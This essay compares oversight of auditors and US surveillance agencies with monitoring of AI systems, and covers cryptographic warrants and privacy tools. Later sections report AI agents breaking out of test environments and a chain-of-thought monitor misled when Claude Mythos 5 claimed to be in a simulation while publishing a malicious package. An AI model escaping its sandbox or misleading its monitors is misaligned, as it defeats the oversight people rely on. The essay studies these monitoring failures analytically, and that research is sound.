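The model for an auditor of auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Before the PCAOB, accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. Deloitte, a rival, did Andersen's last review and gave it a clean result around the time Enron failed. AI evaluators are a much smaller group than accountants, and many of them know each other, so peer review would be a weak safeguard for them too.

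The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board publishes the faults they find, but keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality controls private if the firm fixes them within a year. It can also fine firms and bar them from doing these audits.

There is reasonable evidence that these inspections improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them with those whose governments refused. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly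 to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

However, Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that companies didn't seem to treat the PCAOB's reports as a useful guide to which auditors were better. In 2023, inspectors still found significant faults in 46% of the audits they examined, though this overstates the rate among all audits because they deliberately select risky ones.

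The PCAOB, which inspects audits, has also had a leak. Staff who left it for the accounting firm KPMG, and one who stayed, gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. KPMG staff went back over some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. The case is a good argument for the cooling-off periods that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

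It is unclear how well the evidence applies to AI. Researchers can judge the quality of financial audits by whether companies later go bankrupt or correct their accounts. Nobody has a comparable record of which frontier models later proved dangerous, so it would be hard to tell whether inspections improved evaluators' judgements. Inspectors could more easily check evaluators' conduct, such as undisclosed job offers, missing records or transcripts kept past their deadline, because that doesn't require agreement on how dangerous a model is.

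Inspectors would need to see the evaluator's files, which contain developers' secrets. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, suggests that professional associations consider membership terms giving their overseers access to client information. Secrets could then leak from these associations too. Congress reduced this risk for the PCAOB by making inspection records confidential and protecting them from disclosure in lawsuits. An association of AI evaluators couldn't grant itself that protection, so developers would have to agree in their contracts to let inspectors see the files.

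## How well have rules and audits restrained surveillance agencies?

AI evaluators have worked under confidentiality rules for only a few years, too short a time to show whether such rules hold. American intelligence agencies have a much longer record, and like an evaluator with an employee's access, they can open far more than they are allowed to look at. Since 1978 they have needed approval from a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for much of the spying they do inside the United States. Its judges meet in secret and mostly hear only the government's side, but the government has released many of their opinions, along with inspectors' reports and yearly counts of searches.

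### The phone records

In October 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls on the president's authority alone. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the collection on 24 May 2006 and then renewed its approval about every 90 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Every day, certain large phone companies sent the NSA records of nearly all calls on their networks. The records included both phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not the conversation or the callers' names. The NSA kept them for five years.

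An analyst could start a search only from a phone number for which the agency had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. The search returned that phone's contacts, their contacts, and, in a third step, the contacts of those. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, calculated that if every phone has 75 new contacts, the third step alone takes in 421,875 phones (75 × 75 × 75). The rule about which numbers could start a search therefore provided nearly all the protection.

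The NSA was breaking that rule from the beginning. The U.S. government (2009) told the court that Justice Department lawyers had discussed an "alert list" with the NSA at a briefing on 9 January 2009. The NSA's computers compared each day's new records with this list, which was older than the court's first order. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list that month had passed the suspicion test. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the government had been searching the records in breach of the court's order and contrary to officials' sworn statements.

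The NSA explained that its staff thought the rule covered only the stored archive, not records as they arrived. Judge Reggie Walton replied in March 2009 that this explanation "strains credulity". He found that the NSA had broken the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". The agency also admitted that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system, so officials could have misinformed the court about it unintentionally.

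Walton took away the NSA's power to choose its own starting numbers. Until September, it needed the court's permission for each one unless lives were in immediate danger. In February, almost three years after the written rule took effect, the NSA had installed software that blocked searches from unapproved numbers. In April, it reported that analysts were still querying and storing the records in ways the court had forbidden.

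### The NSA audits itself

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. One, an internal audit from May 2012, counted 2,776 incidents in the previous 12 months in which the NSA had collected, stored, used or shared protected communications without authority. The figure covers all of the agency's surveillance, not just phone records. *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds* (Gellman, 2013) described incidents ranging from serious violations of law to typing errors. Most were unintended, according to CNN's *NSA broke privacy rules ‘thousands of times each year,’ report says* (2013).

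Gellman also described an earlier case in which the NSA intercepted a large number of calls from Washington because a programming error confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20. In another case, the agency kept 3,032 files of call records that the court had ordered it to destroy.

The real total number of incidents may have been higher, because the audit covered only the NSA's headquarters and nearby sites, as Lawfare points out. The NSA's compliance director replied that analysts ran about 20 million database searches a month. That figure gives a sense of scale but not an error rate, since many of the incidents were not searches.

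Walton told the Washington Post that his court had to rely on the information the agencies gave it and could not investigate breaches itself. This helps explain why the alert list ran for more than two and a half years while the court renewed its permission every 90 days.

### Leaving the records with the companies

After the NSA's bulk collection of phone records became public, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, and the NSA stopped the bulk collection that November.

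Under the new law, the phone companies kept their own records. The NSA sent them a number that the court had approved, and they returned the records within two steps of it. In 2017 the NSA still received about 534 million records, counting duplicates, for 40 targets, or more than 13 million per target.

In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had received under the new system since 2015. The companies had sent some records that the NSA had no authority to receive, and the agency could not separate them from the rest. Keeping the records with the companies prevented a repeat of the 2009 breach but made the NSA dependent on the companies' software, which it could not easily check. The NSA suspended the programme by 2019, and its legal basis expired in March 2020. The PCLOB reported that year that the programme had cost about $100 million since 2015 and had twice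 given the FBI information it did not already have.

The programme was probably easier to end because it was of so little use. The FBI's searches of another database are a harder test of rules and audits, since officials regard that database as indispensable.

### What the FBI searched for

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the government make American companies hand over the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. If an American writes to one of those foreigners, the government stores that message too. The FBI receives material on only about 3.7% of the targets, but it can search that material by an American's name, phone number or email address.

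The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the test for each search. The searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow.

Justice Department lawyers found few problems in the first years, but from about 2016 they found more and more searches that failed the test. By 2021 FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Many of these were batch searches, in which an employee runs a long list of names for one stated reason, so one bad decision could cause thousands of breaches.

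In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Unlike the NSA and the CIA, the FBI did not make its staff write down why they were searching for an American, so the department's lawyers often had no way to judge a search afterwards.

A design fault in the FBI's systems also led many employees to break the rules without knowing they had searched Section 702 data. The systems searched that data unless the employee opted out. Engineers had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a threat.

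### Which changes were rules and which were software

| Change | When | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reason for each search about an American | 2019, tightened in 2021 and 2023 | Rule, enforced by software | Reviewed searches that failed the test fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in 2024–25 |
| Section 702 data left out unless the user asks for it | 2021 | Software | Most accidental searches ended |
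| A lawyer's approval for batch jobs | 2021 for large ones, 2023 for all | Rule | Tens of thousands of improper searches in 2019–21, two since September 2023 |
| Deputy director's approval for searches about politicians and journalists | 2022 | Rule, later with a software prompt | None failed the test in 2024–25, but nine sensitive searches lacked approval |
| Approval for every search about an American | 2024 | Law, with a software prompt | 49 of about 9,000 searches lacked it |
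| Ban on most searches made only to find evidence of crime | 2024 | Law, with a software block | Improper searches of this kind effectively ended |

The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each change separately, because the FBI made so many within a few years. The evidence is clearest for the change to the default. The FBI altered its two main search systems in June and August 2021, searches about Americans dropped steeply over the next three months, and the court could see no other explanation for the drop.

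Software could also satisfy a rule on paper only. In 2019 the FBI let staff pick their reason for a search from a drop-down list, and in 2021 the court doubted that this counted as a written statement of facts. The FBI then made staff type the reason, but only after the search ran and before they opened the results, and some employees found ways to read the results without giving one. Since September 2023 staff have had to type the reason before the search runs.

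The block on crime-only searches has a similar weakness. It stops employees only if they honestly select that purpose from a menu.

### The numbers before and after

| Twelve months to November | FBI searches about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures leave out repeats of the same search term, so they are lower than the 3.4 million often quoted for 2021. One investigation into foreign hackers accounts for most of the jump that year. The 2022 figure is still 86% lower than the 2020 figure. The 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress. That year, 28% of the searches found something, down from 38% in 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

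The remaining searches also complied with the rules more often. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 of them, counting repeats, from the year after April 2024, when Congress put many of the reforms into law. They found 68 that failed the test. Of these, 37 were typing errors, 13 left out a filter or were otherwise too broad, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) lists reviews of 17 FBI divisions, in which 0.9% of searches failed overall, but 11.6% failed in one division.

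Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the Inspector General they worried staff were now searching too little and could miss a threat. Some had heard colleagues call the penalty for improper searches "FISA jail". None of the interviewed employees who run searches said they held back themselves, and nobody has studied the causes of the decline. It is therefore unclear how many of the missing searches the FBI should have made.

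### Searches that nobody counted

The figures for 2024 and 2025 are also incomplete. An FBI employee reading a foreign target's messages could open a list of everyone who had corresponded with the target, pick one and see only that person's messages. If the person was an American, this amounted to a search about an American. But the software didn't treat it as a search, so the employee wasn't prompted for a reason or an approval, and no usable record was kept.

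The lawyers who audit the FBI have no access to its search system but sometimes watch staff use it. They learned of the filter in August 2024, concluded that using it counted as a search, and had the FBI switch it off early in 2025. The FBI rebuilt the filter to record each use and prompt users with the usual questions, then turned it back on later that year.

The lawyers thought most of the unrecorded searches would have passed the test, because each one only narrowed a search the employee had already made. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* rightly objects that the true totals are unknown and that nobody can now audit those searches. The lawyers' view of the legal test is plausible, but the approvals and records are still missing.

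The court renewed the programme on 17 March 2026, but the judge raised concerns about similar filters that the FBI, the NSA and other agencies use on the raw data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The Brennan Center, which campaigns for warrants, cites press reports in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that the FBI kept using a second filter after the first was shut down. The public knows of the ruling only through the press, as The American Prospect (2026) notes. In October the government had still not released it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*.

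An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9%. The rate covers only searches that the FBI itself identified as being about Americans and that lawyers then reviewed, so it excludes any search the software never recorded.

A deletion rule also failed unnoticed. The FBI must normally delete unreviewed Section 702 material about five years after the court's authorisation for it expires. In November 2020, an error in a software update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments, and the FBI kept 72,391,011 items too long. Some came from Section 702 and others from ordinary surveillance orders. The court described the problem in an opinion in September 2024, almost four years after the update. By then, staff had opened 130,514 items that should already have been deleted and had shared information from them 193 times.

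An auditor sampling the log would not have caught the filter, because the log didn't record its uses. The alert list came up at a briefing, and the filter was found by people who learned how staff actually worked. Learning that takes time, and the FBI's own audit office has rarely had enough auditors to do it. During the Inspector General's review, the office's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen posts were empty.

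### Section 702 in late 2026

Congress let Section 702 lapse at the end of 12 June 2026, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The House had voted 235–191 in April to renew the law, but in June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill. Collection continues because orders already in force last until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. The current orders run until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

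Clayton, the attorney general and the director of the CIA want Congress to renew the law before Democrats take control in January. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the new majority would probably demand stronger warrant requirements for searches about Americans. A 2024 proposal to require warrants for these searches failed in the House on a 212–212 vote. A federal trial court in New York has since held that the Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

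The government used to argue that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Just Security points out that this argument was strong when there were 200,000 searches a year but is weak now that there are 7,000, especially as most searches find nothing. A warrant would require a judge's decision before the search, whereas an audit comes weeks or months later. But a warrant rule would not have solved the problem with the filter, because employees would have had to recognise that choosing a name from a list was a search.

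The PCLOB judged in 2026 that the 2024 reforms had so far helped Americans' privacy, but that it was too early to assess them fully. The board is in a weaker position because the president dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025.

### Could better technology avoid the bulk store?

After Snowden's disclosures, President Obama asked whether software could let the agencies collect only what they needed instead of storing everything. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence: Technical Options* (2015) that no software technique could fully replace bulk collection for questions about the past. If a phone number first looks suspicious today, only records already stored can show whom it called last year.

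The committee saw more promise in controlling how agencies use the data. Agencies could keep bulk data in a separate system, allow only approved kinds of search, and have software enforce the rules and log every search for auditors. The committee thought this would work better if lawmakers wrote the rules in consistent terms that software could apply.

The FBI's record supports the advice. Changing the default setting worked within months, after years of training and guidance had not. But software applies the rules only to what its designers count as a search, as the filter shows, and errors in the software can go unnoticed for years.

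### When intruders take over the access

People whom no court supervises can also use systems built for lawful monitoring. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case. The intruders used software for police wiretaps that was built into Vodafone's Ericsson switches. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that manages and logs such wiretaps.

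The intruders planted code in the switches that turned on the wiretap functions and sent a copy of each call to one of 14 prepaid phones. The code also altered the commands that engineers used to list what was running, so it didn't appear. The operation was discovered only because an update to the code stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Vodafone then removed the code before the police could trace the listeners. An audit of wiretap records would not have exposed the operation, because the taps left no records.

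Twenty years later, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into at least nine American telecom carriers. US law requires carriers to be able to conduct court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by law enforcement requests under court orders. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching. The agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, so the case is stronger evidence that these systems attract spies than that they make carriers easier to break into.

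Fifteen computer security researchers had warned of this in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015), written when American and British officials wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages. They gave three technical objections. Many secure services delete each key after use so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages, and guaranteed access would mean keeping the keys or something equivalent. It would also make systems more complex, which tends to introduce security flaws. Any company or agency that held the means of access would become an obvious target. The researchers also asked which governments would get access and who would decide.

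The day after the paper appeared, FBI director James Comey told senators he wasn't ready to accept that the task was impossible, because he didn't think the companies had really tried. In 2017 Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein argued that companies already protect powerful keys, such as those they use to approve software updates, and that the government didn't need to hold any key itself.

Rosenstein's comparison is a reasonable answer to the claim that no one can guard such a key. But a company uses its update key only to release software, whereas it would need an access key for every police request, perhaps thousands of times a year and in a hurry. The FBI's batch jobs show how routine use can weaken a careful procedure. In December 2024, after the carriers' breaches, the US cybersecurity agency advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the companies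 carrying the messages can't read.

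## Can the power to monitor be separated from the limits on its use?

People draw different lessons from the surveillance agencies' record about how to run a powerful monitoring tool. Some regard the capability as neutral and think the law should settle who may use it and for what, with audits to catch violations. They can cite the FBI, whose improper searches fell sharply after 2021.

Others think that someone will eventually misuse or steal any capability that exists. They can cite the intruders who took over wiretap software on Vodafone's network in Greece. On this view, the only sure limit is not to build the tool or not to keep the data it searches.

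Cryptographers have also worked on tools that enforce the limits on their own use. The data would stay encrypted for an official without a warrant, or without a second person's consent.

AI companies' monitoring systems are a good test of these views because the companies already run them on a huge scale and are beginning to let outsiders use the results.

### What AI companies already scan

After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. The transcripts came from the team that attacks Anthropic's own models, many tests unrelated to hacking, training exercises and the logs of helper agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work at one minute each. The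 search found the four known break-ins again.

An agent's own words can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the main incidents, the new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents. But the monitors that read a model's chain of thought afterwards would have missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor's assessment relied on that claim.

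The live monitors are recent. In August Anthropic described a classifier that checks an agent's action before it runs. If the agent seems to be escaping its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Until then, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact.

Anthropic also monitors its customers. In July, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June. In January, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. The figures don't show how many conversations the software examined, and some bans may be unrelated to dangerous requests, since the company also enforces rules on which countries may use Claude.

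Gaps in monitoring can go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's safety classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the dangerous exchanges. An audit of the log would have found nothing wrong, as with the FBI's unrecorded searches. Rules and audits work only if the people using a system can't also turn off its records, even by accident.

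A company can hardly refuse to build such a tool, since much of it is an ordinary language model with instructions about what to look for. The company can still choose not to keep the transcripts, but Anthropic needed months of stored records to discover the January break-in in August.

### Letting an outsider search

Anthropic's agreement with METR on the break-ins covers transcripts from outside the period when the break-ins occurred, and it allows employees to share confidential information. This kind of access lets the overseer search for things the company didn't think to check or would prefer not to find. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

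An overseer's access also gives a second organisation the power to misuse the system. A person who can search for agents that hide their errors can usually use the same tool to search for a journalist's name. A government that couldn't get the data from the company might demand it from the overseer. Customers' conversations are far more sensitive than test transcripts, which mention few real people.

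Anthropic tightly limits outside researchers' access to Claude conversations. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) names three outside partners: METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, excluding those of business customers. METR's sample came from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The researchers never received raw transcripts, and the company released only aggregate findings.

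Under these terms, a researcher can learn how common a kind of conversation is but can't look up a specific person. The researcher also can't read a conversation to check whether the software interpreted it correctly, which matters because a persuasive transcript can mislead a monitor.

### Changing what a lie detector detects

A probe that reads deception from activations raises a different problem, because its purpose comes entirely from its training examples. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

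score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations, and training sets the w's and b so that lies score higher than honest replies. The arithmetic is not specific to lying. If someone labelled the same transcripts by whether the user supports the government, the same program would produce a probe for political opinion, as long as the activations contained that information.

A model's activations may well contain information about a user's political opinions, since Claude Opus 4.6's apparently held a guess about one user's native language. A probe for political opinion could therefore flag people who never stated their views, whom a keyword search would miss. Retraining a probe also takes little data, since 100 labelled transcripts were enough for some of Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors. A political probe would presumably make mistakes on unfamiliar cases, as theirs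 did, but that would protect nobody if the people using it didn't care about false accusations.

A deception probe that shows when an agent is hiding its reluctance to follow an order would help an overseer spot sabotage, but it would equally help the model's operator train away reluctance to follow unlawful orders.

A probe is easier to restrict than a search box, because it is a fixed list of numbers. A secure enclave could run only probes that several parties had approved. But reviewers can't tell from the numbers what a probe detects. They would need to retrain it themselves on the labelled examples, or test it on cases where they know the answer.

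### Warrants enforced by cryptography

In 2014, the White House was planning to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and require a court order for each search. Joshua Kroll and Edward Felten of Princeton and Dan Boneh of Stanford proposed a way for cryptography to enforce such orders. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a post by Felten, describes three parties: a court, an investigator and a company that holds the data. A simplified version works like this:

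1. The phone company encrypts each customer's records separately and gives the whole encrypted collection to the investigator. Only the court can produce the keys.
2. The investigator asks the court for an order covering one phone number.
3. If the court agrees, it publishes a sealed version of the order. This can be a hash of the order and a long random number. Without the random number, anyone could hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and see which one matched.
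4. The court gives the investigator the key to that customer's records. The company doesn't learn which customer it was.
5. If someone later challenges the search, the court reveals the order and the random number, and anyone can check them against the published code.

Under the protocol Felten describes, an investigator can't read a record without a court order, and the court can't deny having issued one. Felten reports that the protocol was reasonably fast in experiments, even with national-scale data. If it had protected the NSA's phone records, analysts couldn't have searched them from unapproved numbers, as they did for almost three years.

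The court's master key would open everything, so it would be worth stealing. Cryptographers can split it among several holders. Suppose the secret is 7, the height of the line y = 7 + 3x at x = 0. A judge receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. An inspector receives the height at x = 2, which is 13, and a privacy board the height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the secret, so two who conspire can still open every record. One of them alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

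Some designs make access slow on purpose. In one proposal for locked phones, each phone secretly picks other people's phones at random as delegates. Police would need officials' approval to identify the delegates and would then have to physically find them. The delay might be tolerable in a murder case but would make mass searches impractical.

Warrants for named people are little use when the investigator doesn't yet have a suspect. In *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) tested a technique for this case that finds the overlap between lists without revealing the rest. Police with lists of the phones near each of three robberies would learn only the numbers that appear on all three. An overseer of AI could use the same method to find agents that had both posted on an unauthorised message board and contacted an outside company, without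 reading every agent's log.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a way to audit agencies whose records and rules are both secret. The agency would publish mathematical proofs that its records follow the rules, without revealing either. The system would also prevent backdating and make the agency accountable for deletions.

These schemes check that an order exists, but the harder question is often whether it was justified. A commenter under Felten's post, signing as the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, objects that a state can label a whistleblower a criminal and then obtain a valid warrant to search the database. The objection is strong, since the surveillance court repeatedly renewed its approval of the NSA's phone programme for years. Automatic deletion has a similar limit. A system can make encrypted records unreadable by destroying its keys on schedule, but it can't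 delete a copy that an investigator has already opened and saved.

### Sharing an answer without the data

Secret ballots let the public learn who won an election without learning how anyone voted. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this structured transparency. They define it as a system that enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. They divide the task into five parts. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a chatbot gave harmful advice to suicidal users:

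| Part | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The people running the calculation can't read the conversations |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the published figure to a particular user |
| Input verification | The conversations really came from the public chatbot |
| Output verification | The agreed program really produced the figure |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the program or its permissions alone |

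Trask, who later worked on the enclave trials, and his colleagues see three obstacles. Anyone who receives a copy of data can use it however they like. It is hard to share one fact without revealing others, as when a person shows a whole driving licence to prove their age. And someone must also oversee any inspector who sees everything. Trask and his colleagues think cryptography can largely solve the last two problems, but that the copying problem "can never truly be solved".

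Output privacy has a cost that matters a great deal for investigations. The usual technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to each answer so that no single conversation affects it much:

P(answer with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without it)

With ε set at 0.1, including or excluding a conversation makes any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The noise typically shifts a simple count by about 10 in either direction. If 5,000 of 250,000 conversations contain harmful advice, an error of 10 is trivial. But if an overseer asked how many of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contained a break-in, the noise would hide the true answer of four. Structured transparency with strong output privacy can therefore show how common a widespread problem is, but it can't detect a rare one.

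These tools also don't ensure that they are used for a good purpose. Trask and colleagues call them "morally agnostic" and note that a company could study its users' data in perfectly encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them. Someone has to decide which questions are acceptable, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over that decision.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who holds the limit

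The US military began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to lift the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

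Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for either use, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon replied that it would not give a supplier a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time to ask for exceptions.

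On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Days later Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. He had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its product was dangerous.

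America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's best argument, which is that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that officials who answer to voters should make decisions about war. Anthropic's executives don't answer to voters. But "all lawful uses" leaves the organisation being restrained to apply the limit to itself, and the NSA searched phone records unlawfully for years before the court overseeing it found out.

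The two courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws differ:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Also to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
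| Free speech claim | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because of a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The judges also described the limit differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that it existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or the risk scores the military version gave them, so it had no way to tell whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise. It also couldn't alter or switch off a model it had delivered.

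The appeals court majority looked at the model's training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model. These accounts are compatible because Anthropic can't reach into a model the Pentagon already has, but it trains the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which should reveal common refusals but could miss rare ones.

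Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop hostile sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that under the majority's reading, even a software firm that can cut off a customer for not paying could count as a risk. A company that built a warrant check into a surveillance tool could also count as one if the Pentagon didn't want the check.

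On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September decision stands in the meantime. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

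*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by September, and *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael has ruled out the company's return. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own model out of some uses, but the Pentagon would lose the capability only if every capable supplier refused.

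### What each design costs the investigator

| Design | What can still go wrong | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and audits | Uses that nobody logs, or that a lenient court allows | Some time, and perhaps searches that staff are afraid to run |
| Keeping no data | Someone else may keep it | Any question about the past |
| A supplier's contract | Anything the supplier can't see | Little, unless the supplier withdraws |
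| Limits trained into a model | Reworded requests, or another supplier's model | Some lawful tasks the model refuses |
| Cryptographic warrants | Unjustified orders, conspiring key-holders, saved copies | Speed, and the freedom to browse |
| Aggregate answers only | Harmful questions that the rule-makers approve | Individual cases, and the chance to check the software's judgement |

The cryptographic designs go furthest in separating the power to monitor from the freedom to use it at will, but, like enclaves, they suit investigators who know what they are looking for. A mixed design might work better for open-ended investigations. Software in a sealed machine could scan every transcript, and the overseer would need a second party's approval to open the flagged ones. Anthropic's search would have needed a handful of approvals if the second scan had worked well.

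To check what the software had missed, the overseer would still have to open a random sample of the remaining transcripts. If 3,000 of them contained no break-ins, the overseer could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. But across the 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan didn't flag, there could still be as many as about 472,000 break-ins. To lower that upper bound to 100, the overseer would have to open about 14 million transcripts, which would be a large intrusion on privacy.
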